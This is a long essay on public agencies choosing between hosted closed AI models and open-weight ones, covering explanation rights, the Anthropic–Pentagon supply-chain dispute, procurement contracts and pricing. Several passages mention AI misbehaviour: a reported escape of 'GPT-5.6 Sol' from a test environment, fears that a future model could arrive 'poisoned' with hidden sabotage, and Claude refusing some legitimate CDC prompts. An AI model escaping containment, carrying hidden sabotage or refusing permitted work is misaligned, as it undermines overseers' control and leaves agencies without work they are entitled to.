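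An agency does not need a model's weights to give the kind of explanation the CJEU described. Suppose a ministry uses a language model to recommend whether to approve hardship loans. It could take a rejected application, remove one missed rent payment and run each version 50 times, because the answers may vary. If the model recommends refusal 45 times with the missed payment and 10 times without it, the applicant learns something they can understand and dispute. Whether access to the weights would allow a better explanation is a separate, technical question.

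The ministry still needs the version of the model that made the recommendation. It also has to describe the procedure it used, which is difficult if that procedure included a supplier's hidden prompt or filter. The model's own explanation of its recommendation may be no more reliable than the one the firm gave the Austrian customer.

### What the current rules require

The EU's AI Act adds duties for deployers, its term for organisations that use an AI system. The strictest apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include deciding who qualifies for public benefits but not sorting consultation responses. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them. Public authorities must also register their use of these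 systems and, under Article 27, assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one.

None of this requires open weights. Deployers have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only if those logs are under their control. An authority that runs the system on its own server controls all of them, while a customer of a hosted service may have only what the supplier passes on. Six months could be too short for an appeal that takes a year, so an authority would be wise to keep the logs longer.

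Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them shortly before they were due to begin. Data Protection Report (2026) lists the new dates, which cover both providers and deployers:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone uses listed in Annex III, such as benefit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
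| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use get more time to comply. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the high-risk duties generally apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the new date. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) lists a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which the original Act set at 2 August 2030. An authority that introduces a system in 2027 could therefore have several years before it must meet these duties, though it would have to obey the GDPR in the meantime.

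Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of most kinds of Annex III system to make a decision that affects them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in the Vienna case, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated.

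It is less clear when people can use the right to an explanation in the EU AI Act's *Article 86*, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amended Act's *Article 113* keeps that as the general start date and postpones parts of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right seems to have begun. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so an authority could argue that the right doesn't cover any systems until December 2027.

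The UK relies more on publication. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe what a tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses and how people can appeal. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than law.

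Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the public register had only 33 records that January. This is not a compliance rate, because the number of tools that should have been registered is also needed to calculate one. But with so few records, people had little chance of finding out from the register whether a tool had played a part in their case for nearly a year after the rule took effect. They could not ask for an explanation of a tool they did not know about.

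### When officials don't know where an output came from

Recent problems with generative AI in government have often had a simpler cause than secret weights. In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. In their evidence, the police mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee, saying that it came from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant.

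A similar problem arose in Australia, where the employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to repay part of the fee, and the corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model.

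Publishing the weights would not have prevented either mistake. The police force could have run an open-weight model on its own server and still put the same invented match in its report, and its chief could have been just as wrong about the source. The force had no record of which statements came from an AI tool, and nobody had checked them. Agencies can fix both problems without changing models.

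### Explaining a decision without the weights

Defenders of hosted models can therefore agree that public bodies owe people an explanation without agreeing that this requires open weights. The law mostly requires reasons for the decision, which a responsible official can give. Appeals against officials' decisions already work without examining the officials' brains. If a letter refuses a benefit because the claimant earned £40 too much in March, the claimant can check that against a payslip, whatever software helped to write the letter. The CJEU's ruling supports this view, since it treated even a full formula as a poor explanation. So does Article 86, which concerns the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

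This is a strong reply for decisions that follow clear rules, where an official can check each step against the file. It is also a fair objection to the claim that publishing a model's weights would by itself help a claimant.

The reply is weaker if the model's output is itself the reason for the decision. Suppose a model rates grant applications from one to ten and officials reject everything below five. An official can write a paragraph about the weaknesses of an application that scored four, but the score caused the rejection. Houston's school district made a version of this reply when it called the EVAAS score just one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. Smith did not believe it, because the district had made low scores official grounds for not renewing a contract.

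One way to tell the two situations apart is to count how often officials disagree with the model. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to depart from risk scores such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances that the tool could not take into account. No single rate is correct for every agency, and a good model on an easy task might need few corrections. But if officials had followed a model in all of 1,000 difficult cases, the agency would struggle to persuade a court that the officials were making the decisions. It would then need to explain and test the model's output directly, using the same version of the model and the complete instructions. A supplier could promise to preserve both for as long as appeals last, or an agency with an open-weight model could keep them itself.

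## The case from control: who can read the data, change the model or end the service

An agency that can explain every decision may still not want to depend on a supplier. If it uses a hosted closed model, its prompts leave the institution, the supplier can change how the model behaves, and the supplier or a government can end the service. Contracts and accredited clouds reduce all of these risks. Some of the protections make the unwanted act technically impossible, but others are only promises by the supplier.

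### Prompts that leave the institution

If a ministry uses a hosted model to process responses to a planning consultation, the supplier receives everything in them, which may include names, addresses and complaints about neighbours. The contract can forbid the supplier to train on the text, limit how long it keeps copies and specify the country where it stores them. The ministry can also delete names before sending the text, but a phrase such as "my bungalow behind the bakery" may identify someone just as well.

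Accreditation adds outside checks. In June 2025 US officials authorised Claude at FedRAMP High and at the military's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the highest cloud security levels for unclassified information, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order also describes a stronger protection on the Pentagon's own systems, where Anthropic only delivers the model and cannot see the prompts or the risk scores a monitoring tool gives them.

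Neither kind of protection overrides the law of the supplier's country. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists foreign legal access to data among the reasons governments want their own AI. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities with a valid legal order demand data that a US provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad, and an Austrian ministry cannot prevent this by contract.

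Local deployment lets an institution use a model without sending sensitive data to anyone else. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face did this when it investigated the July break-in, using an open-weight model on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. But institutions also lose data that they keep themselves. The same newsletter describes a hacker who used valid credentials to get into Romania's land registry and wiped its database and backups. A ministry with a weak security team might be safer with a good cloud company, at least from criminals.

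### Changes to the model's behaviour

A supplier's safeguards can unintentionally interfere with public work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this, and the California court found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless. Still, the agency depended on Anthropic to restore part of a tool it was already using.

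Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has no safeguard that can block an answer. Once on a Pentagon system, the model stays the same, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Anthropic can only supply a complete new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. Testers send prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with a baseline.

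This arrangement prevents the unannounced changes that trouble researchers. It gives less assurance about what a new version contains, because a tester who tries 10,000 prompts may miss behaviour that appears only in response to one particular phrase. That risk became the central issue in the largest legal dispute so far over a government's dependence on a closed model.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

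US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they began discussing putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

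Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

For the Pentagon, the issue was who decides how the military operates. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that no supplier would hold "veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, one of his officials, later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop the limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

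Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products at once, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth ordered the designation the same day and made it formal on 3 March. He also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that this last order had no basis in statute.

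Civilian agencies acted within days. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. On 2 March the health department told its employees to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access by 3 March, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of that week.

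### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The California court ruled for the company on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, and held that one of the statutes, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, concerns covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms.

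The government had changed its argument by then. In March Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it could not do this, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned", meaning Anthropic had hidden something harmful in it.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, accepted a version of that argument on 25 September. It voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas had put aside the worry about a kill switch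 and stressed that the model was unpredictable (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. The California court also accepted that many suppliers of military software could add unwanted functions to an update without being detected. In its view, Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and argued in public. The appeals court let the Pentagon treat a supplier's influence over its next model as a risk in itself if officials had reason to distrust that supplier.

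The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

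### Who ended the service

The appeals court's ruling gives critics of closed models considerable support. The court found the Pentagon's fear of the next version reasonable, even though the Pentagon had isolated systems, its own testers and more bargaining power than almost any other customer. Critics can argue that a town council, which has none of those advantages, has more reason to worry.

The developer of an open-weight model, like the developer of a closed one, decides what goes into the next version, and users cannot tell the developer's intentions from the weights. Their advantage is that they can keep the old version indefinitely. The Pentagon's installed copy of Claude also stayed the same, but Anthropic supplied it under an agreement that either side could refuse to renew.

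Defenders of closed models can point out that the government, not Anthropic, ended the service, and that Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government also ended the service for housing regulators and veterans' staff, who had no part in the argument about weapons. Their supplier contracts could not protect them from their own president's decision. A local server would not have protected them either, because a government can also ban a downloaded model, as the federal order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows.

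The government also remained interested in Anthropic's models after it moved to stop using them. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time.

People who fear the state more than the supplier may see Anthropic's two limits as a reason to prefer closed models. If the Pentagon had downloaded an equally capable open-weight model, no company would have been able to negotiate over surveillance. The Pentagon replies that elected governments should set such limits, and that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for law. That is a strong argument about who should decide, but it doesn't help much if, as Anthropic claimed, the law has not caught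 up with the technology.

### A downloaded copy and its successors

Open weights remove one form of dependence, because a developer cannot recall a downloaded file, but an agency still needs hardware to run the model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which take up about 1.56 terabytes. An agency would need at least 20 of the 80 GB processors described earlier just to hold them. Tanner and colleagues note that the most advanced chips depend on single companies and single countries at several stages of production, so a ministry that no longer depends on a model supplier still relies on its chip supplier. The agency must also comply with the model's licence, which for K3 permits self-hosting and fine-tuning but requires a separate agreement from high-revenue companies that resell access to the model.

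A saved model also becomes outdated. One trained in 2026 will have no information about a planning law passed in 2028 unless the ministry puts the text into the prompt or fine-tunes the model. The ministry will eventually want a newer model, but by then the developer may have stopped publishing weights, either by choice or because a government prohibited it.

Several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which makes it an obvious concern. In July Uren described reports that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on such models. It had promoted AI as a good for all humanity, but he doubted that it would remain comfortable with companies releasing ever more powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Draft export controls followed in October 2026. Such controls could prevent foreign agencies from getting new models, though the agencies would still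 have the files they already held.

The US government was also considering restrictions. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, by training K3 on Fable's outputs. Moonshot had already denied such accusations, and several researchers questioned whether there had been enough time for distillation on that scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that possible responses were sanctions and the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions.

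The choice between those measures matters to anyone already running a Chinese model. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains that sanctions could restrict Americans' dealings with a company, while an Entity List designation would mainly restrict what others may export to it. A listing would therefore do little by itself to stop a US university from running a copy of K3 that it had already downloaded. At the end of July, both measures were still threats. An executive order from June stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of model releases.

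### The industry letters

Companies quickly responded. On 22 July nearly 200 startups asked the Trump administration not to ban American access to Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few large suppliers. Two days later a group including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a broader letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. It also argued that open weights let customers keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and run it wherever they like.

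The letter began with 25 signatories. OpenAI and Google joined within a day or so, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The later list includes Amazon, which was absent at first, but not Anthropic.

On 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights give customers more control, but disagreed that they reliably help defenders more than attackers. He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter chip export controls and action against large-scale distillation.

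Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the processors that self-hosted models need, and Meta publishes open weights. Anthropic sells closed models and was the alleged victim of the distillation. The two sides' agreement about customer control is therefore more telling, as is the letter's admission that developers lose control of weights after release. They disagree about how much danger that loss of control creates.

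The matter was still unsettled at the end of the year. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It argued that their benefits, such as lower AI costs, reach companies in every sector. An agency that adopts an open-weight model can expect to keep its copy, but later versions may not be available to it.

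### Managed interdependence

Governments often discuss these worries as "digital sovereignty". China used the term to justify state control over information and the exclusion of foreign platforms, while European governments have used it more broadly to mean a whole society's ability to make its own choices about technology. Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, define AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI.

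They argue that almost no country can be completely independent, because AI depends on minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people from many places. Owning one part doesn't bring control of the rest. Under a 2024 partnership, the United Arab Emirates owns data centres through its state-aligned company G42, but Microsoft has operational control. Attempts at independence can also waste public money on systems that perform worse than foreign ones, or protect domestic companies from competition.

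Their alternative is "managed interdependence". A government first maps what it depends on at each level, then decides which weaknesses it can afford to fix. It uses several suppliers and partners, and writes contracts and technical standards that make them easier to replace. Countries that cannot pay for frontier training should concentrate on open-weight models, fine-tuning and the ability to test models independently. Singapore has taken a similar approach with SEA-LION, a project of about $52 million to build models for Southeast Asian languages without trying to match frontier models.

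Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft help fund both institutes, which say that donations did not influence the findings. The conclusion suits large suppliers because it accepts that governments will keep buying from them. It is also hard to dispute for a country that makes no advanced chips.

A European ministry with contracts at three American companies is protected if one of them raises prices or withdraws a model, but not if the US government restricts all three. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that contractual safeguards have limits under geopolitical stress. The ministry therefore needs a fallback that the US government cannot switch off. The most obvious candidate is a downloaded model on a local server, even if it is less capable.

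For the planning consultation, this would mean writing the script to work with more than one model and running the 500 labelled responses through the fallback every few months. The ministry would have to pay for a server that it hopes not to need. But if it had to switch suddenly, it would already know how many more errors the fallback makes. The US health department told its staff to look for alternatives on the Monday after a Friday afternoon ban.

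## The case for hosted closed models

A ministry can tolerate a more error-prone fallback model for a few weeks, but if it used the model all year, citizens would face the extra errors throughout. Defenders of hosted closed models think this matters more than who holds the weights. In their view, a public body that chooses a weaker tool on principle leaves citizens to bear the consequences.

Suppose a ministry decides 20,000 hardship loans a year. If officials get 4 per cent of cases wrong with the better model and 6 per cent with the weaker one, the weaker model leads to 400 more wrong decisions. The applicants can appeal, but many won't, and those who win after eight months will have gone without money for rent in the meantime. Defenders of hosted closed models count these errors as failures of accountability too, because a body that has to answer for its mistakes should avoid the ones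 it easily can. The percentages are illustrative, and finding the true difference requires tests on real government work.

*Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission on EU policy by the think tank CFG, says, "Governments often need the best available technology, not the best open technology." CFG wants public contracts to support European open-weight developers, and it accepts that the capability gap between open and closed models has narrowed. But it expects closed models to remain better for many uses, and thinks that forcing agencies to use inferior open ones would harm services and discredit the case for sovereignty.

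*Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used OpenAI's tools for literature reviews that had taken days or months, and produced most initial reports in under 30 minutes. It also reports that Georgia's revenue department cut the time to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. OpenAI picked these examples for a sales announcement. They measure speed, not accuracy, and neither compares ChatGPT with an open-weight model, which might have digitised the tax form just as quickly. They are better evidence that agencies can do useful work with a hosted service without building anything first.

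### What an accredited service provides

FedRAMP spares each US agency from investigating the same cloud service from scratch. The supplier documents how it secures the service, an outside assessor checks the claims, and each agency uses the resulting file to decide whether to authorise the service for its own work. The file also sets out which security tasks remain with the customer. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had received authorisation at the Moderate level, which covers controlled but unclassified information. It used FedRAMP 20x, a newer and faster route that relies more on automated checks and continuing evidence about how the supplier runs the service.

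The certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) reported for ProPublica that suppliers pay the assessors who verify their claims, and that the small federal office responsible for cloud security was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Companies also pay their financial auditors, so the arrangement isn't worthless, but it depends on a regulator with enough staff to notice lenient assessors.

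Other protections come from the contract. OpenAI promises not to train its models on what ChatGPT Enterprise customers send or receive. Its announcement gives no retention period for that text, so an agency still has to negotiate one. Under the first government deal, data stayed in the United States and agencies got detailed administrative controls, according to the reseller Carahsoft's page *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*. Round-the-clock support with guaranteed service levels was an add-on.

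Customers can also often choose a dated version of a model and log every request they send to it. This helps with appeals, but Baltes and colleagues warn that commercial models can change while their version identifiers stay the same. For now, an agency mostly relies on the supplier's assurance that a dated version hasn't changed, plus whatever it learns by rerunning its own labelled examples.

### How GPT-5.6 reached government

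OpenAI gave selected partners access to its GPT-5.6 models in late June 2026, in a trial involving the US government. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) described GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model the government had cleared for release through this kind of access process. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. News of its use in government appeared in August, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Kelley that federal customers had been able to use it since 10 July. The health department made several of the models available to all its staff late that month.

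The wait was so short because GPT-5.6 didn't need a new authorisation. FedRAMP had authorised the service as a whole in April, when its most powerful model was GPT-5.5. An agency that runs its own models would have had to download the new one, perhaps buy more processors, and repeat its security checks before anyone could use it. Defenders of hosting can fairly say that few agencies would have done that by the end of the summer.

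The same feature is a weakness if an agency mistakes the certificate for a judgement about the model. The health department could not tell from an April security file whether GPT-5.6 would answer its staff's questions better or worse than GPT-5.5. An agency can run 500 labelled cases through a new model in a day, but it takes longer to find out how the model handles rare or awkward ones.

The July break-in at Hugging Face clearly showed a limit of cloud security certification, which was not designed to assess how a model behaves when it has tools and a goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced of the three GPT-5.6 models, was one of those that escaped from OpenAI's test environment. On 23 July Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said he did not want companies that approached security in that way in the federal marketplace. Agencies could still use GPT-5.6 through the authorised service. That isn't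 necessarily inconsistent, because the models had escaped from a test, not from ChatGPT Enterprise.

The public has less information than the agencies do. Lawfare pointed out that people outside government cannot see what special "government versions" suppliers may have provided or the results of the tests agencies should run before using them.

### Who keeps the system running

Running a model for a whole department requires staff as well as hardware. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes slightly more than four people on 40-hour weeks, or five allowing for holidays. The ministry doesn't need night cover to sort consultation responses, but it would need it for a service that tells people where to find emergency housing.

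The staff needed to run models locally are hard to hire. Madison Alder of FedScoop reported that the US government's personnel office had 500 engineers in its Tech Force recruitment programme, roughly half its initial goal. In Europe, CFG reports fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, since it covers people who can develop cutting-edge models, while a ministry needs people who can keep a server running. CFG argues more convincingly that the leading suppliers' advantage lies increasingly in what surrounds the weights, such as safety tools, compliance work and the ability to improve all of it quickly. These do not come with a downloaded model.

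*What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports a similar case from inside government, made by Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at the General Services Administration (GSA). When agencies work alone, they spend months getting permission to operate a system and then run separate pilots, many of them "solving the same problems over and over and over again". With USAi, its shared AI platform, GSA takes on what Palmer called the "boring work" of buying and testing. He compared this with the government's move to cloud computing, which he said took decades.

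This is a good argument against every agency running its own server, but a weaker one for closed models. A central government team could do the same routine work for an open-weight model and spread the cost over dozens of agencies, or a cloud company could do it under contract. The work costs money whoever does it. GSA began charging agencies for USAi in September 2026, with a platform fee on top of usage costs (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

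### One correction for every user

A hosted supplier handles requests from many customers, so it can notice a pattern of misuse that no single customer would see. It can then close the accounts responsible or change a filter for every user at once. When the developer of an open-weight model finds a fault, it can only publish a corrected file. Each institution has to hear about the file, test it and install it, and some never will. The International AI Safety Report, cited by CFG, warned that nobody can ensure "that all existing copies receive safety updates".

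The advantage is largest for services open to the public and for stolen accounts. It matters less for the ministry's consultation script, which only a few officials use for one routine task. Customers also have to let the supplier see their prompts, because it cannot spot misuse otherwise. The Pentagon keeps its prompts on its own systems, where Anthropic cannot see them, so it has to look for misuse itself, much as it would with a downloaded model.

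Central correction also conflicts with the promise that a dated version will stay fixed, which suppliers advertise as another benefit. A supplier can't repair a fault in a dated version without changing it, and the agency then no longer has the version that made last month's decisions. Suppliers can reduce the conflict by leaving the weights alone and changing the filters around them, but a changed filter can still alter which applications get an answer. A bad update would also reach every agency at the same time, whereas agencies with local copies would probably install it at different times.

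The best compromise is probably for the supplier to announce the correction, run both the old and corrected versions for a few months, and let each customer choose when to switch. An agency that wants this should put it in the contract, because the supplier saves money by retiring the old version early.

### Someone to hold responsible

If a model fails, a supplier under contract can owe a ministry refunds, repairs and help with an investigation, while the developer of a freely downloadable model generally owes it nothing. The Australian government got back part of what it had paid for a faulty report because it had a supplier, Deloitte, that it could ask for a refund.

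US agencies now have standard contract terms to start from. In 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put certain protections into AI contracts, and GSA responded with a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). After two rounds of public comment, GSA issued a shorter version in the autumn and made it mandatory from 19 October. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that the response was mostly relief.

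The final clause protects more than the text of prompts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed testing whether information reveals how the government operates, even if no single record does. GSA's definition of "government usage context" now uses nearly the same test. If a health agency suddenly sent thousands of questions about one virus, for example, the pattern alone could reveal an outbreak before the agency announced it.

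The clause requires much less on the quality of answers. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty, so a supplier that tried and failed has probably complied. The government can also ask for documents and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement left over from a 2025 executive order, and may evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers whose content they disliked.

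Contract terms written for hosted services can also fit open models badly. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected in August that a revised draft might exclude open-source AI. A developer who has only published a model's weights may have no reason to sign anything, so an agency would need another company to accept the obligations.

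Even a good contract only settles matters between the agency and the supplier. Cooley's guide warned that agencies can lose indemnities by self-hosting. These indemnities cover legal claims over a model's output, and an agency should check whether they extend beyond copyright. They don't transfer the duty to give a claimant reasons. Houston's school district had a contract with SAS and still had to defend its teachers' scores in court. Under the EU's AI Act, an authority that uses a high-risk system also has duties of its own, whatever it has agreed with the supplier.

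Defenders of hosting would have a stronger case if they claimed less for contracts. A contract gives an agency a way to recover money and demand answers after something goes wrong. The agency is still accountable to the public, and it needs enough staff to know when to complain.

### A dollar for the first year

Much of the recent growth in government use came from near-zero prices. In August 2025 GSA began signing AI deals under OneGov, its programme for buying on behalf of the whole government. GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the earlier contract price was $191 per user a year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Anthropic and Google made similar offers, and by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI tools.

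The offers began to run out in the autumn of 2026:

| Supplier | First offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50 per cent off usage, no licence fee and no minimum, from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, extended to the end of October 2026 | 40 per cent off usage and no minimum |
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | The same offer, extended to 28 February 2027 |

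The OpenAI terms come from GSA, and state, local and tribal governments can use them too. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported the Anthropic terms, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported Google's second extension.

In a March paper quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Tillipman warned that a nominal price makes a deal look low-risk while the true costs "arrive later". She thinks agencies get locked in by habit rather than by technical barriers, because staff build up projects and ways of working that are painful to move. As they do, the government loses bargaining power. Staff who lose a tool they rely on may also turn to ones their employer hasn't approved. In a Thomson Reuters study from the same summer, 27 per cent of government professionals reported using such tools.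 Dudley saw a precedent in the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and took from it the lesson that nothing is really free.

The renewals so far look better than Tillipman feared. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their prices from almost nothing, as everyone expected, but neither charges full price, and agencies can leave without having committed to a minimum. In March, several agencies cut off Claude within days of a presidential order, which suggests that habit doesn't keep agencies from dropping a model when ordered to. But they had no choice, and it is unclear how much work they lost.

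Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had hoped that renewals would bring transparent prices based on what agencies used. The new usage pricing is a step in that direction, but the research firm Gartner says it makes costs hard to predict, because suppliers don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. A percentage discount doesn't make the bill predictable either. If a newer model has the same list price per token but uses three times as many tokens to reason through a case, an agency with a 50 per cent discount pays 1.5 times what the old model would have cost at full price. GSA calls the OpenAI deal "stable, discounted pricing", but although the discount is stable, the list price may change.

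GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings but doesn't explain the calculation in its announcement. Any comparison with list prices would overstate the savings, since few agencies would have bought a full-price licence for every employee.

Tillipman advised using the cheap period to secure good terms and "build the capacity to walk away". The next deadline for OpenAI's customers is the end of 2028, and an agency that has kept a tested fallback will be better placed to bargain.

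## The case for fully open, publicly built models

An agency's fallback will usually be an open-weight model from a company that has said little about how it trained the model. Advocates of fully open models think open weights alone are not enough. They want developers to publish the training code and the training data, or at least a full account of the data, under a licence that allows reuse. Many also want public institutions to build the models, since companies have little reason to publish so much.

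Meta said only that it trained its open-weight Llama 3.1 on "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from its own products. Dingemanse (2024), a language researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, thinks Meta chose this wording to minimise its legal exposure. Dingemanse calls the weights, which Meta did publish, the "most inscrutable element" of a model.

Without access to a model's training data, nobody can tell whether it contains the questions in a test. Suppose a public test has 500 questions and 100 of them were in one model's training data. If the model gets 95 per cent of those right and 60 per cent of the rest, it scores 67 per cent and beats a model that scored 65 per cent with none of the questions in its training data. With the data, anyone can search for the questions, remove any they find from the test and score the model again. A ministry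 choosing a model can avoid the problem more simply by testing on its own unpublished files, so this argument matters more for published benchmarks.

Authors and newspapers can search published training data for their own work. If only the weights are public, they have to try to make the model reproduce a passage, and failing to do so is weak evidence that their work wasn't used.

Researchers also use the training data to find out where a model's behaviour came from. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, says outside researchers have used its published material to find gaps in its models' medical knowledge and trace the origins of the models' reasoning. This work requires good search tools, because one person would need more than 80,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the Swiss model described below. Finding a sentence in the data shows that the model could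 have learned from it, but doesn't show that the sentence caused a particular answer.

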